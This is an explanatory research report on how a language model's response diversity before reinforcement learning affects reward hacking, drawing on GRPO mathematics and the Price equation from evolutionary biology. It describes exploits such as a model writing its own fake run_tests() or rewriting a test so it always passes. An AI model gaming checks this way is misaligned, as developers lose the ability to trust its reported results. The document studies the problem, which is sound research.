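# How output diversity before reinforcement learning shapes which reward exploits a language model finds

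## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by scoring responses the model generates and making the better-scoring ones more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, and sometimes a model learns to exploit a flaw in it, scoring well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Training can only strengthen responses the model already produces occasionally, so the range of responses at the start of a run may affect how soon hacking begins and which flaw the model exploits.

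### A model that writes its own test

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained two small open models from the Qwen3 family on 992 programming exercises from the website LeetCode. One exercise gives three integers and asks for the largest number obtainable by joining their binary forms in some order (for 1, 2 and 3 the answer is 30). According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but the prompt does not include it. In some sampled answers, the model writes its own run_tests(), which the training environment runs by design. If this function passes, the response earns as much as a correct solution, even if the function checks nothing. The reward is half a point for code that compiles and three more for passing.

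The model is a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, as distinct from the true goal, which in this case is a program that solves the exercise. An exploit is a kind of response that earns proxy reward without achieving the true goal, and reward hacking is learning to produce exploits because they earn proxy reward. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that this happens so readily because training reinforces an exploit just as it would reinforce a real solution.

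Studies define "hack" differently. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, count a response as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. Deng and colleagues label a response a hack if the model's run_tests() would pass a placeholder program that only returns 0, even when the model's solution is correct. Hacking rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

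### Where the starting policy comes from

After pretraining a language model to predict text, developers train it further in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce example responses written by people or by another model. Preference tuning uses comparisons between responses. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank responses, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model, called the policy, is trained against that reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program such as a unit test supplies the score. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, describes SFT as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste and RLVR as teaching judgment.

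SFT can teach a model a response it would never have produced on its own, because the training examples come from outside the model. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) point out in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* that RLVR can only reinforce what the model samples.

The order of the stages varies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, describes SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and finds that reinforcement learning gained more after DPO than directly after SFT. It adds that most recent open reasoning models use only some of the three. *Rufus-Air* (2026) and the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) both put RLHF last, after the verifiable-reward stages, so preference tuning comes too late to influence hacking in those stages. This report therefore uses "starting policy" to mean the policy at the start of the reinforcement learning run under study, whatever training came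 before.

### One step of GRPO

Deng and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A step begins with a batch of prompts, 16 in their default setup. For each prompt the policy samples a group of responses, again 16 by default, and the environment gives each one a reward r. GRPO then compares each response with the rest of its own group:

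A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is the response's advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in responses with positive advantage and lowers it for those in responses with negative advantage. The further A is from zero, the stronger the push. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than about 20% in one update, and some versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference model. In the basic version, every token in a response has the same advantage. If a response with positive advantage contains a half-finished algorithm followed by a fake run_tests(), the update makes both parts more likely.

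The table works this through for groups of eight, with reward 1 for passing and 0 for failing. (Rewards of 3.5 and 0.5, as in the run_tests() case, would give the same advantages, because the normalization removes the scale.)

| Group of eight | Advantage of each passing response | Advantage of each failing response | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 exploit, 7 failures | 2.47 | −0.35 | 0.11 |
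| 1 exploit, 3 honest solutions, 4 failures | 0.94 | −0.94 | 0.25 |
| 1 exploit, 6 honest solutions, 1 failure | 0.35 | −2.47 | 0.11 |
| 8 exploits | 0 | none | 0 |

Even if the exploit is the same text in the first three rows, it gets seven times as much push when nothing else passes as when six honest solutions also pass. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives the general formula for a group of eight: a passing response gets √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that passes. Subtracting the mean would by itself favour a lone passing response, with 0.875 in the first row against 0.5 in the second. Dividing by the standard deviation widens that gap. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), mentions a proposal to drop the division for this reason. Dropping it would put less weight on hard questions that the model rarely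 gets right.

In the last row, all rewards are equal, so each equals the group mean, every advantage is zero, and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. If each response passes with probability p, the probability that all G responses in a group get the same reward is p^G + (1 − p)^G. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026), an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempted 37,970 math problems eight times each, and on 51.4% of them it got either all eight right or all eight wrong. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples new ones.

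Group size therefore matters for a rare exploit. An exploit that appears in 1% of responses is missing from 92% of groups of eight and about 53% of groups of 64. If the model also cannot solve the exercise honestly, it learns nothing from those groups. It also learns nothing from a group made up entirely of exploits, so once hacking has taken over a prompt, the reward does not push the policy away from it.

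### Entropy, diversity, reward variance and propensity

People use "diversity" for several quantities that can move separately.

Token entropy is the most common measure, since a training run can log it with almost no extra computation. At each position the policy assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and the entropy at that position is −Σ p ln p, in nats. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.056. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, average this over all positions in the sampled responses and call a rapid decline during training "entropy collapse". Sampled responses then become nearly identical, and the advantages provide less information about which response was better.

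Token entropy measures only how uncertain a model is about each next token. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Illusion of Diversity* that a model can keep token entropy high by choosing at random among plausible tokens without exploring anything useful.

Response diversity is how much whole responses to the same prompt differ from one another. Punjwani and Goldblum measure it in several ways. The simplest is the number of distinct four-token sequences divided by the total number of four-token sequences. Another uses a classifier to judge whether two solutions take the same approach, groups the solutions into clusters based on those judgments, and divides the number of clusters by the number of solutions. Sixteen solutions in four clusters would score 0.25.

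These can disagree because a model can vary its wording without varying its strategy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) splits the total entropy of correct solutions into the entropy over strategies plus the average entropy of wording within a strategy. A policy that always uses the same algorithm but phrases it in 1,000 equally likely ways has 6.9 nats of entropy, all from wording. A policy that picks evenly among four algorithms and writes each in one fixed way has about a fifth as much, 1.4 nats, all from strategy.

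How much this matters in practice is less settled. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), token entropy and the variety of five-token sequences moved closely together during training, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 over four settings on one model. In a Qwen3 model, however, Punjwani and Goldblum found that token entropy rose from 0.237 in the base model to 0.251 after a DAPO run and 0.265 after a DAPO run four times as long, while the clustering measure fell from 0.100 to 0.096 to 0.091. These changes are small and come from only 30 competition problems, but they are enough to make token entropy a poor substitute for measuring strategies directly.

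Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses passes. If c out of n samples pass, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 passes in 16 samples, pass@1 is 0.125 and pass@8 is 0.77. Fu and colleagues caution that pass@k, which researchers often read as a sign of diversity when it is high, also depends on per-sample accuracy and does not directly measure variety of strategy. Pass@k also counts exploits as passes if the test has a loophole.

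Reward variance is the spread of proxy reward among responses to one prompt. For pass-or-fail rewards it equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the pass rate, so it peaks at 0.25 when half the responses pass. Koyluoglu shows that the total size of the advantages in a group is proportional to the square root of this variance. Reward variance is therefore a good measure of how much a group will move the policy, but not of the direction, because a group of four exploits and four failures has the same variance as a group of four honest solutions and four failures.

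Propensity is the probability that the starting policy produces a particular exploit on the training prompts. The obvious way to estimate it is to sample many responses and count how many contain the exploit. Lyu and colleagues did this for a small Qwen2.5 model on math problems, looking for 14 families of junk answers that language-model judges sometimes accept as correct, such as a lone "{". Only 19 of 174,760 responses, about one in 9,200, fell into any of the families.

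The false-positive rate is the share of cases in which the judge or test accepts the exploit. Lyu and colleagues multiply it by propensity and the number of responses per step to get exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step. At 256 responses per step, their unmodified model would have had an exposure below 0.03, or roughly one rewarded exploit every 36 steps, even with a judge that accepted every junk answer. In the run_tests() case, the false-positive rate is 1 for any self-written test that passes, so for a given number of responses, exposure depends only on propensity.

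None of the general measures determines propensity. Imagine two policies that each answer the binary-number exercise in about 200 tokens. The first chooses between two equally likely tokens at almost every position, varying names, comments and loop styles, but adds a fake run_tests() only once in 10,000 responses. Its token entropy is about 0.69 nats. The second writes the same failing solution every time, token for token, and its only choice is whether to add a fake run_tests() at the end, which it does 30% of the time. That choice has an entropy of 0.61 nats, or about 0.003 nats per token averaged over the response. The second policy has less than a two-hundredth of the first one's token entropy but 3,000 times its propensity.

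### How soon, and which exploit

The question of this report has two parts. The first is how quickly hacking takes over, measured in training steps. The step at which this happens is called onset, and it depends on the threshold chosen. Deng and colleagues place onset at the first step where at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. Lyu and colleagues use a much lower threshold, a rise of five percentage points over the starting rate that lasts for two evaluations in a row. Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacks more at the start does not always reach onset sooner.

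The second part of the question is direction, meaning which exploit a model ends up using when several are available. In the environment that Khalifa and colleagues built, a model can rewrite the test so that it always passes, or change the problem into one it can solve. One of their trained models did almost nothing but rewrite the test, while another only changed the problem. Someone who wants to patch an environment before training would need to know which exploit to expect.

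If preference tuning narrows a policy before the run, one might expect hacking to start later or not at all, because exploits tend to be unusual responses and narrowing makes those rarer. Suppose a fake run_tests() appears once in 1,000 responses before narrowing and once in 100,000 after. A run of 300 steps at 256 responses per step draws 76,800 responses. Without any reinforcement, the first policy would produce about 77 exploits, while the second would have a nearly even chance of producing none. Consistent with this reasoning, Deng and colleagues report that sampling more responses per prompt can make hacking start earlier, which they attribute to a better chance of finding a rare hack.

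There is also reason to expect the opposite, because narrowing can remove honest approaches that compete with exploits, including the less common ones that solve the harder exercises. In the table above, an exploit that shares its group with three honest solutions has an advantage of 0.94. If those three solutions fail instead, its advantage rises to 2.47. Deng and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why ordering the exercises from easy to hard led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. They suggest that correct answers to the hard exercises, which come late, are scarce, so hacks face weaker competition.

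Both mechanisms could operate in the same run, so the disagreement is about what a given round of tuning removes. Neither expectation covers the possibility that tuning makes the exploit more common. This could happen if the fine-tuning examples often end with a test, because writing run_tests() would then be part of the model's usual style, and tuning would narrow the policy toward that style.

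## How selection acts on the variation a policy starts with

Preference tuning might delay hacking by making exploits rarer, or speed it up by removing the honest solutions that compete with them. An equation from evolutionary biology describes both effects. It gives the change that selection causes in a population's average trait in terms of the variation the population had beforehand. The same equation holds exactly for a policy in an idealized form of reinforcement learning, where the policy's responses are the population and reward is fitness.

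### The Price equation

Take a population with several types, numbered i = 1, 2 and so on. Type i makes up a share p_i of the population and has a trait value z_i, such as its height. Its relative fitness w_i is the number of offspring it leaves per head divided by the population average, so w averages 1. If offspring are exactly like their parents, type i's share in the next generation is w_i p_i. Writing E for an average over the population and z̄ for the average trait, the change in z̄ is

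Δz̄ = Σ w_i p_i z_i − Σ p_i z_i = E(wz) − E(w)E(z) = Cov(w, z)

The middle step uses E(w) = 1. Suppose 20% of the plants in a field have red flowers and leave 1.5 times the average number of seeds. Set z = 1 for red plants and 0 for the rest. Then E(wz) is 0.30 and E(z) is 0.20, so the covariance is 0.10 and the share of red plants rises from 20% to 30%. If all or none of the plants were red, the covariance would be zero and selection would not change that share.

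Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, derived this result for gene frequencies. The full equation has a second term, E(wΔz), for traits that change between parent and offspring. In genetics this term averages out if inheritance is random with respect to the gene. Price pointed out that the equation also works outside genetics. For example, if a student's chance of passing a course depends on IQ, the equation gives the difference in average IQ between those who enter and those who finish.

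The equation is true by construction, because w is whatever growth each type turned out to have. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank stresses this in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), calling the equation a notational description of change. To predict anything, one has to add an assumption about what determines w.

### Heritability, fitness and correlated traits

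Offspring usually resemble their parents only in part. Plant and animal breeders handle this with the breeder's equation, which the American animal scientist Jay Lush popularized in his textbook *Animal Breeding Plans* (1937):

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average trait of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population, which is Cov(w, z) again. R, the response, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. The heritability h² is the slope of the line that predicts offspring's trait from the average of their two parents. If offspring average a + h²z, where a is a constant, then the response is Cov(w, a + h²z) = h²Cov(w, z). For example, if a field of plants averages 100 cm, the breeder takes seed from plants averaging 110 cm, and the heritability is 0.4, the next generation will average 104 cm.

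Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from Ronald Fisher's book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), describes how selection changes average fitness. Setting z = w in the Price equation gives Cov(w, w) = Var(w), so selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Only the additive genetic variance counts, which comes from gene effects that add up and pass to offspring. The theorem covers only the change caused by shifting gene frequencies, so average fitness may not rise if, for example, fitter animals also compete harder with one another. A fixed proxy reward avoids this complication because a response's score does not depend on what else the policy samples.

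Russell Lande extended the breeder's equation to several traits in a 1979 paper on the evolution of brain and body size, two traits that share some of their genes:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here z̄ is a list of average trait values, and G is a table with each trait's additive genetic variance on the diagonal and the genetic covariances between traits elsewhere. The selection gradient β lists how steeply relative fitness rises with each trait when the others stay fixed. With a single trait, β is S divided by the total variance V, so the response is (G/V)S. This is the breeder's equation, since G/V is the heritability.

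With two traits, an unrewarded one can rise. Imagine a programming environment in which the reward depends on how many edge cases a solution handles (trait 1) and ignores how many tests the response writes for itself (trait 2). Careful solutions tend to include tests, so the traits covary. For simplicity, assume that each update passes on all the variation among responses. Let the variances be 1.0 and 1.5, the covariance 0.6 and β = (0.2, 0). Then:

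- edge cases handled: 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0 = +0.20
- tests written: 0.6 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0 = +0.12

A small penalty on tests might not stop their number from rising. With β = (0.2, −0.05), the number of tests still grows by 0.12 − 0.075 = 0.045 per update. A model that often writes tests is more likely to write a fake run_tests(), so rewarding honest work could make an exploit more likely before the exploit itself has been rewarded.

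### Reward as fitness

Training changes a model's parameters, which changes the shares of its behaviours. Whether the shares change as the Price equation predicts depends on the update rule. Suppose a policy chooses among a fixed set of behaviours and has one adjustable number, a logit η_i, for each, so that behaviour i has probability p_i = e^(η_i) / Σ e^(η_j). Ordinary gradient ascent moves the logits in the direction that raises average reward fastest for a given change in the logits, while the natural gradient takes the direction that raises it fastest for a given change in the probabilities.

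Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show that the natural gradient in this case simply raises each logit at a rate equal to its behaviour's average reward r_i. The probabilities then follow

dp_i/dt = p_i(r_i − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's average reward and t is training time scaled by the learning rate. This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) makes the same connection and gives a version in discrete steps, in which each probability is multiplied by e raised to its reward and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. (Ordinary gradient ascent on the logits brings in an extra factor of the behaviour's own probability, which favours common behaviours even more.)

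The replicator equation is the Price equation with relative fitness equal to 1 + (r_i − r̄)dt. For any trait z of a response, therefore, dz̄/dt = Cov(r, z). If the trait is reward itself, the covariance is the reward variance:

dr̄/dt = Var(r)

This is Fisher's theorem for a policy. If instead z is 1 for a particular exploit and 0 for everything else, z̄ is the exploit's share p, and

dp/dt = p(r_exploit − r̄)

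The factor p is initially the exploit's propensity. The factor in brackets is the exploit's advantage over the average response, and this advantage shrinks as honest solutions become more common. If a passing response earns 1 and the judge accepts the exploit only some of the time, r_exploit is the judge's false-positive rate on the exploit.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the reward, σ, which multiplies both rates above by 1/σ. Average reward then rises at a rate of σ instead of σ², and learning speeds up most where the variance is small. If the exploit is the only response that passes an exercise and makes up 1% of samples, its share grows at a rate of 0.0099 without the division and 0.0995 with it.

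### Similar variance, different exploits

In the table, honest successes and exploits both earn a reward of 1, and failures earn 0. A developer might hope that tuning policy 1 would produce policy 2, which has more honest successes and hardly any exploits. In policy 3, tuning has removed honest successes and left the exploit unchanged.

| | Honest success | Exploit | Failure | Reward variance | Exploit's initial growth rate | The same, divided by σ |
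|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.218 | 0.0136 | 0.0292 |
| Policy 2 | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 0.3999 | 0.240 | 0.00004 | 0.00008 |
| Policy 3 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.106 | 0.0176 | 0.0542 |

Between policies 1 and 2, reward variance rises by a tenth while the exploit's growth rate falls about 340-fold. Propensity accounts for a factor of 200, and competition accounts for the other factor of 1.7 because the gap between the exploit's reward and the average narrows from 0.68 to 0.40. Exposure counts rewarded exploits without regard to competition, so it would fall 200-fold. Dividing by σ raises the ratio of the two growth rates only slightly, to about 357.

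Policy 3 has half the reward variance of policy 1, so its average reward would rise more slowly, but its exploit would grow 29% faster, or 86% faster after division by σ. Lower reward variance is therefore not a reliable sign of less hacking.

These rates are averages over many possible runs. At 256 responses per step, policy 2 would produce no exploit in 97% of steps, so in any one run its exploit would grow in rare jumps. A 340-fold difference in initial growth also does not mean a 340-fold difference in onset time, because an exploit grows faster as it becomes more common.

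The replicator equation also limits the exploit's share. Two behaviours with the same reward grow by the same percentage, so their ratio never changes. In policy 1, honest successes outnumber exploits 15 to 1, so the exploit levels off at one response in 16 as failures disappear. In policy 3 it would level off at one in six, and in policy 2 at about one in 6,000. To take over entirely, the exploit must either earn a higher reward than an honest solution or appear on exercises that the model cannot solve honestly.

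Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, apply a similar analysis to GRPO with an unreliable test. They group responses into good and bad and define J as the rate at which the test accepts good responses minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. In their model, bad responses die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. When they added noise to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learning Python, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

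This offers limited reassurance, even though most tests are better than chance. The model gives all bad responses the same chance of passing, whereas an exploit passes far more often than an ordinary failure. In policy 1, the test accepts every good response and about 3% of the bad ones, so J is 0.97, yet the exploit still grows. As ordinary failures disappear, exploits make up a growing share of the remaining bad responses, and J falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues do allow for error rates that change during training, but a high initial J is still a poor guide to whether a rare exploit that always passes will grow.

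### What reward variance does to speed

Language models do not train by exact natural gradient, so the link between variance and speed needs separate proof. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, found an upper bound on the gradient of the average reward for a single prompt:

size of gradient ≤ 6Lγσ^(2/3)

L is the response length, γ measures how sensitive the model's logits are to its parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of reward over responses to that prompt. If σ falls to an eighth of its value, the bound falls to a quarter. This holds even when the average reward is poor, so a model that fails in the same way every time gets almost no gradient.

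The next experiments used seven text-generation datasets and the pretrained models GPT-2 and T5. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with a low average reward and almost no reward variance, and reinforcement learning did little for those prompts. Raising the learning rate or the sampling temperature did not solve the problem, nor did adding a reward for entropy. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand worked better. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore increase the starting policy's reward variance, even if it makes the responses more alike in other ways.

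These experiments predate GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so makes up for some of the loss when the variance is small but not zero.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a lower bound on the training time needed to raise average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to Var(r)^(−1/3), where Var(r) is the variance of the proxy reward under the starting policy, averaged over training prompts. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes the bound ten times larger. The bound applies to increases in the true reward as well as the proxy, since both can change only as fast as the policy does.

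They also proved an upper bound on training time in a simplified model with a separate logit for every response. If the reward model scores one good response well above all others, training time is at most proportional to the inverse of that response's starting probability. This holds even if the reward model ranks the remaining responses incorrectly.

To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with several reward models. A stronger reward model served as the true reward, in place of human preferences. One proxy ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them nearly equal scores, so its reward variance was only 0.111. The other proxies had variances between 0.314 and 0.630, and the true reward had 0.256. After one pass through the data, the correlation between reward variance before training and improvement was 0.982 for the reward used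 in training and 0.834 for the true reward. The perfectly accurate proxy with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies.

Those correlations are based on at most seven reward functions, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The more important limitation for diversity is that the reward changed while the starting policy stayed the same, so the correlations don't show what would happen if a narrower policy were trained on the same reward.

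In a further test with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every starting policy and the largest rise in proxy reward. Because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise to match.

### When a behaviour moves against its covariance

Ordinary training can make a behaviour that goes with lower reward more common, whereas the natural gradient should make it rarer, because the two measure the distance of an update differently. Frank writes the change in parameters as Mf + b + ξ, where f is the slope of performance, M is a metric that rescales it, b is a bias such as momentum and ξ is noise. In natural selection, M is the covariance of the traits in the population. In a learning algorithm, the designers choose M, and ordinary gradient descent scales the slope equally in every direction. The full natural gradient requires inverting a matrix with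 as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, which Razin and colleagues call impractical for large language models.

Frank's earlier paper, *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015), describes natural selection as an algorithm for accumulating information and mentions that reinforcement learning might one day fit the same framework. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) worked out a version of Lande's equation for language models. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math problems. Among responses to the same problem, longer ones were slightly less likely to be correct, with a covariance of −0.0042 between log length and reward. Ten steps of training nevertheless raised the average length from 585 to 964 tokens.

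Their explanation divides all possible changes to the policy into independent directions, numbered k. Each has a Fisher information μ_k, which measures how much the policy's outputs change for a small step in that direction. For a behaviour z and reward r, let z_k and r_k be their correlations with direction k, scaled by their own spread. Then

Cov(z, r) = Σ z_k r_k + a remainder that no parameter change can reach

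dz̄/dt = Σ μ_k z_k r_k

The covariance weights all directions equally, while ordinary gradient ascent gives more weight to those that change the outputs most. Suppose there are two directions and no remainder. One has μ = 10 and contributes z_k r_k = 0.001, and the other has μ = 1 and contributes −0.005. The covariance is −0.004, but the behaviour grows at a rate of 10 × 0.001 − 1 × 0.005 = 0.005.

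In the Qwen3 model, the largest μ was 10 to 100 times the typical one. From the starting policy alone, the formula correctly predicted that responses would lengthen on the math problems and on logic puzzles. It also predicted that they would shorten when a prompt asked for a direct answer in at most 32 tokens. The weights were the same on both math tasks, so the prompt as well as the model affects which behaviors change readily. Lin and colleagues also calculated that a damped natural gradient, which reduces the influence of directions with large μ, would remove 85–87% of the predicted growth in length while keeping 87–96% of the predicted gain in accuracy.

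The formula predicted three signs correctly on one small model, which is modest support for it. The first actual GRPO step also slightly reduced length. The paper attributes the later growth to pushes along the leading directions, which add up from step to step, while the other pushes point in inconsistent directions. So the formula seems better at predicting a trend than a single update.

The evidence covers length and formatting, not exploits. If the result carries over, two exploits with the same propensity and reward could still become more common at different rates, because the model changes more easily in the direction of one of them. Counting exploits in the starting policy's samples would not reveal this difference.

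### Where the match fails

In the replicator equation, every behaviour on every prompt has its own logit, but in a language model they all share parameters. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives that, under GRPO, this sharing makes a strategy's growth on one problem depend on the responses to all training problems, each weighted by its advantage and by a coupling term. The coupling between two responses is large when making one more likely also makes the other more likely. A fake run_tests() that earns reward on one exercise can therefore spread to exercises where the policy has never sampled it. The limit of one response in 16 for policy 1 would no longer hold, because hacks learned on unsolvable exercises would raise the exploit's share on solvable ones.

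In an extreme case, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, with roughly equal probability. Alice answers questions labelled "Distribution: A" correctly and refuses those labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob does the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on A questions only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63. On B, which had the same questions under a different label, accuracy fell from 0.40 to zero.

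One could treat refusing B questions as a trait correlated with answering A questions, as in Lande's equation, though nobody could have measured that correlation from the training responses, which were all to A questions. The experimenters built the link in deliberately, so their result shows that selection can work this way but not how often it does.

Shared parameters can also make a behaviour with above-average reward less likely, which never happens in the replicator equation. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, found this in tasks where a model acts over many turns, such as shopping on a simulated website. Successful and failed attempts had similar internal representations, so an update that made a failure less likely also made similar successes less likely. During parts of training, the average probability of correct attempts fell.

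Another difference is that some training runs penalise the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the starting policy. The objective becomes average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference. In the replicator equation, this replaces each reward r_i with r_i − λ ln(p_i/s_i), where s_i is the behaviour's probability under the reference. The probabilities stop changing when each p_i is proportional to s_i e^(r_i/λ).

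With the penalty, an exploit's starting share can have a permanent effect. If only the exploit earns reward on an exercise and λ is 0.2, an exploit that starts at 2% ends up at 75%, while one that starts at 0.01% ends up at 1.5%. Without the penalty, both would approach 100%. With λ at 0.1, even the rarer one would reach 69%, so a weak penalty gives little protection. The closest parallel to the penalty in biology is a steady flow of migrants from a population that selection has not touched.

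Finally, GRPO does not recombine responses the way sexual reproduction recombines genes. Recombination can separate a useless gene from a useful one beside it, and can bring useful genes from different parents together in one offspring. Under GRPO, a half-finished algorithm is separated from the fake run_tests() that follows it only if the policy also samples one without the other. Sampling does provide some mixing, since the policy chooses each token in turn and can follow the opening of one rewarded response with the ending of another, but a policy that writes nearly the same response every time does very little mixing.

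## What breeding and laboratory evolution show about starting variation

In the replicator equation, a type that is absent at the start never appears, and a rare one contributes little at first. Real populations also mutate, so experiments are needed to show how much the starting mix matters. Biologists have studied this by founding some populations from a few individuals and others from many, then applying the same selection to all.

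A bottleneck is a sharp fall in population size that leaves only part of the population's variation. The survivors may by chance carry unusual variants, or common ones in unusual proportions. Their descendants can then differ from the original population for many generations, which is called the founder effect.

### What a small founding group loses

James (1971), in *The founder effect and response to artificial selection*, worked out the loss for one gene with two variants (alleles), one of which raises the trait that the breeder wants. He concentrated on the additive case, in which each copy of the favourable allele adds the same amount. The response to selection is then proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the allele's frequency. A group of n founders carries 2n copies of the gene. If the allele has frequency p in the source population, averaging over all possible founding groups gives

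E[x(1 − x)] = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/(2n))

On average, a population started from n founders loses a fraction 1/(2n) of the additive variance, and its first-generation response to selection falls by the same fraction. The loss is 25% with two founders and 5% with ten.

Rare alleles fare much worse. The chance that a founding group contains at least one copy is 1 − (1 − p)^(2n).

| Founders | Early response kept | Chance of including an allele at 20% | Chance of including an allele at 1% |
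|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 59% | 4% |
| 10 | 95% | 99% | 18% |
| 40 | 99% | nearly 100% | 55% |

A single pair thus keeps most of the variance but almost none of the rare alleles. If selection is strong and the later population is large, a favourable allele that survives the bottleneck nearly always takes over, so the last two columns also give the share of lines that end up with it. James notes that replicate lines need not become more alike as the number of founders rises. For an allele at 1%, lines differ most with 34 founders, when about half the lines carry it. Nearly all lines lack it with two founders and have it with several hundred.

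James compared the theory with unpublished data from D. E. Robertson, who selected fruit flies (*Drosophila melanogaster*) for the number of bristles on one side of the thorax. The lines began with 2, 10 or 40 founders and continued with 10 or 40 parents per generation, with four to eight replicates of each combination. After 30 generations, the lines with 10 parents had gained 2.6, 4.6 and 4.0 bristles from 2, 10 and 40 founders respectively. With 40 parents, the gains were 7.2, 7.2 and 6.3, so starting from a single pair did not visibly reduce the gain.

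This pattern would make sense if most of the gain came from alleles that were already common, because even a single pair usually carries those. But Robertson had evidence that rare alleles supplied much of the gain, and James conceded that the theory might not explain the result.

A bottleneck can even raise additive genetic variance. For *The Effect of an Experimental Bottleneck upon Quantitative Genetic Variation in the Housefly* (1986), Edwin Bryant and colleagues founded housefly lines with 1, 4 or 16 pairs, let the numbers recover and measured eight body traits. Additive variance generally rose. It was highest in the four-pair lines for the five traits linked to overall body size, and in the one-pair lines for two others.

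This is possible when gene effects do not simply add up. A recessive allele affects the trait only in individuals with two copies, so while it is rare it contributes almost nothing to additive variance. If its frequency is 5%, about 81% of single pairs drawn from the population lack it. In most of the other pairs its frequency is 25%, so many more of their descendants will have two copies. Averaged over all pairs, including those that lack the allele, the additive variance from this gene is about 24 times that in the source population.

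Along with this increase, the housefly lines declined in viability, as one would expect if harmful recessive alleles had become common. A faster early response also does not imply a higher final one. James calculated that a bottleneck reduces the final response to weak selection on a rare recessive allele by a fraction 1/(4n²), which is 6% for one pair.

### Population size during selection

A population that stays small keeps losing alleles by chance, a process called genetic drift. Alan Robertson analysed how this limits the response to selection in *A Theory of Limits in Artificial Selection* (1960). For additive alleles of small effect, the total response is at most about 2N times the first generation's response, where N is the effective number of parents. This is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift, and it is usually smaller than the actual number of parents.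 A line with ten effective parents could gain at most about 20 times its first generation's response.

Frankham, Jones and Barker (1968), in *The effects of population size and selection intensity*, tested how population size affects selection for abdominal bristles in fruit flies. In 27 of their lines, they bred from the top 10%, 20% or 40% of flies for 12 generations, using 10, 20 or 40 pairs of parents. Realized heritability, the response per unit of selection applied, averaged 14.6% with 10 pairs, 16.2% with 20 and 18.3% with 40. The smallest lines responded about a fifth less per unit of selection than the largest. If the effective number of parents equalled the actual number, drift alone would lower additive variance in the smallest lines by roughly 11% relative to the largest, averaged over the 12 generations.

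Individual lines varied more than these averages did. Across the five replicates with 10 pairs and 40% selection, realized heritability ranged from 11.3% to 21.8%, so one small line could easily exceed a large one. Each line also began with as many flies as it later had parents, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference arose at founding.

In the second part of the study, Jones, Frankham and Barker (1968) continued selection to 50 generations. Total response generally rose with the product of population size and selection strength, as Robertson's theory predicts, but the theory otherwise fitted poorly. Results varied between replicates, especially the smaller ones, and some lines responded in waves. The researchers attributed much of the response to a few genes, or combinations of genes, with large effects. A rare combination may take several generations of mating to form, after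 which the response to selection can suddenly speed up.

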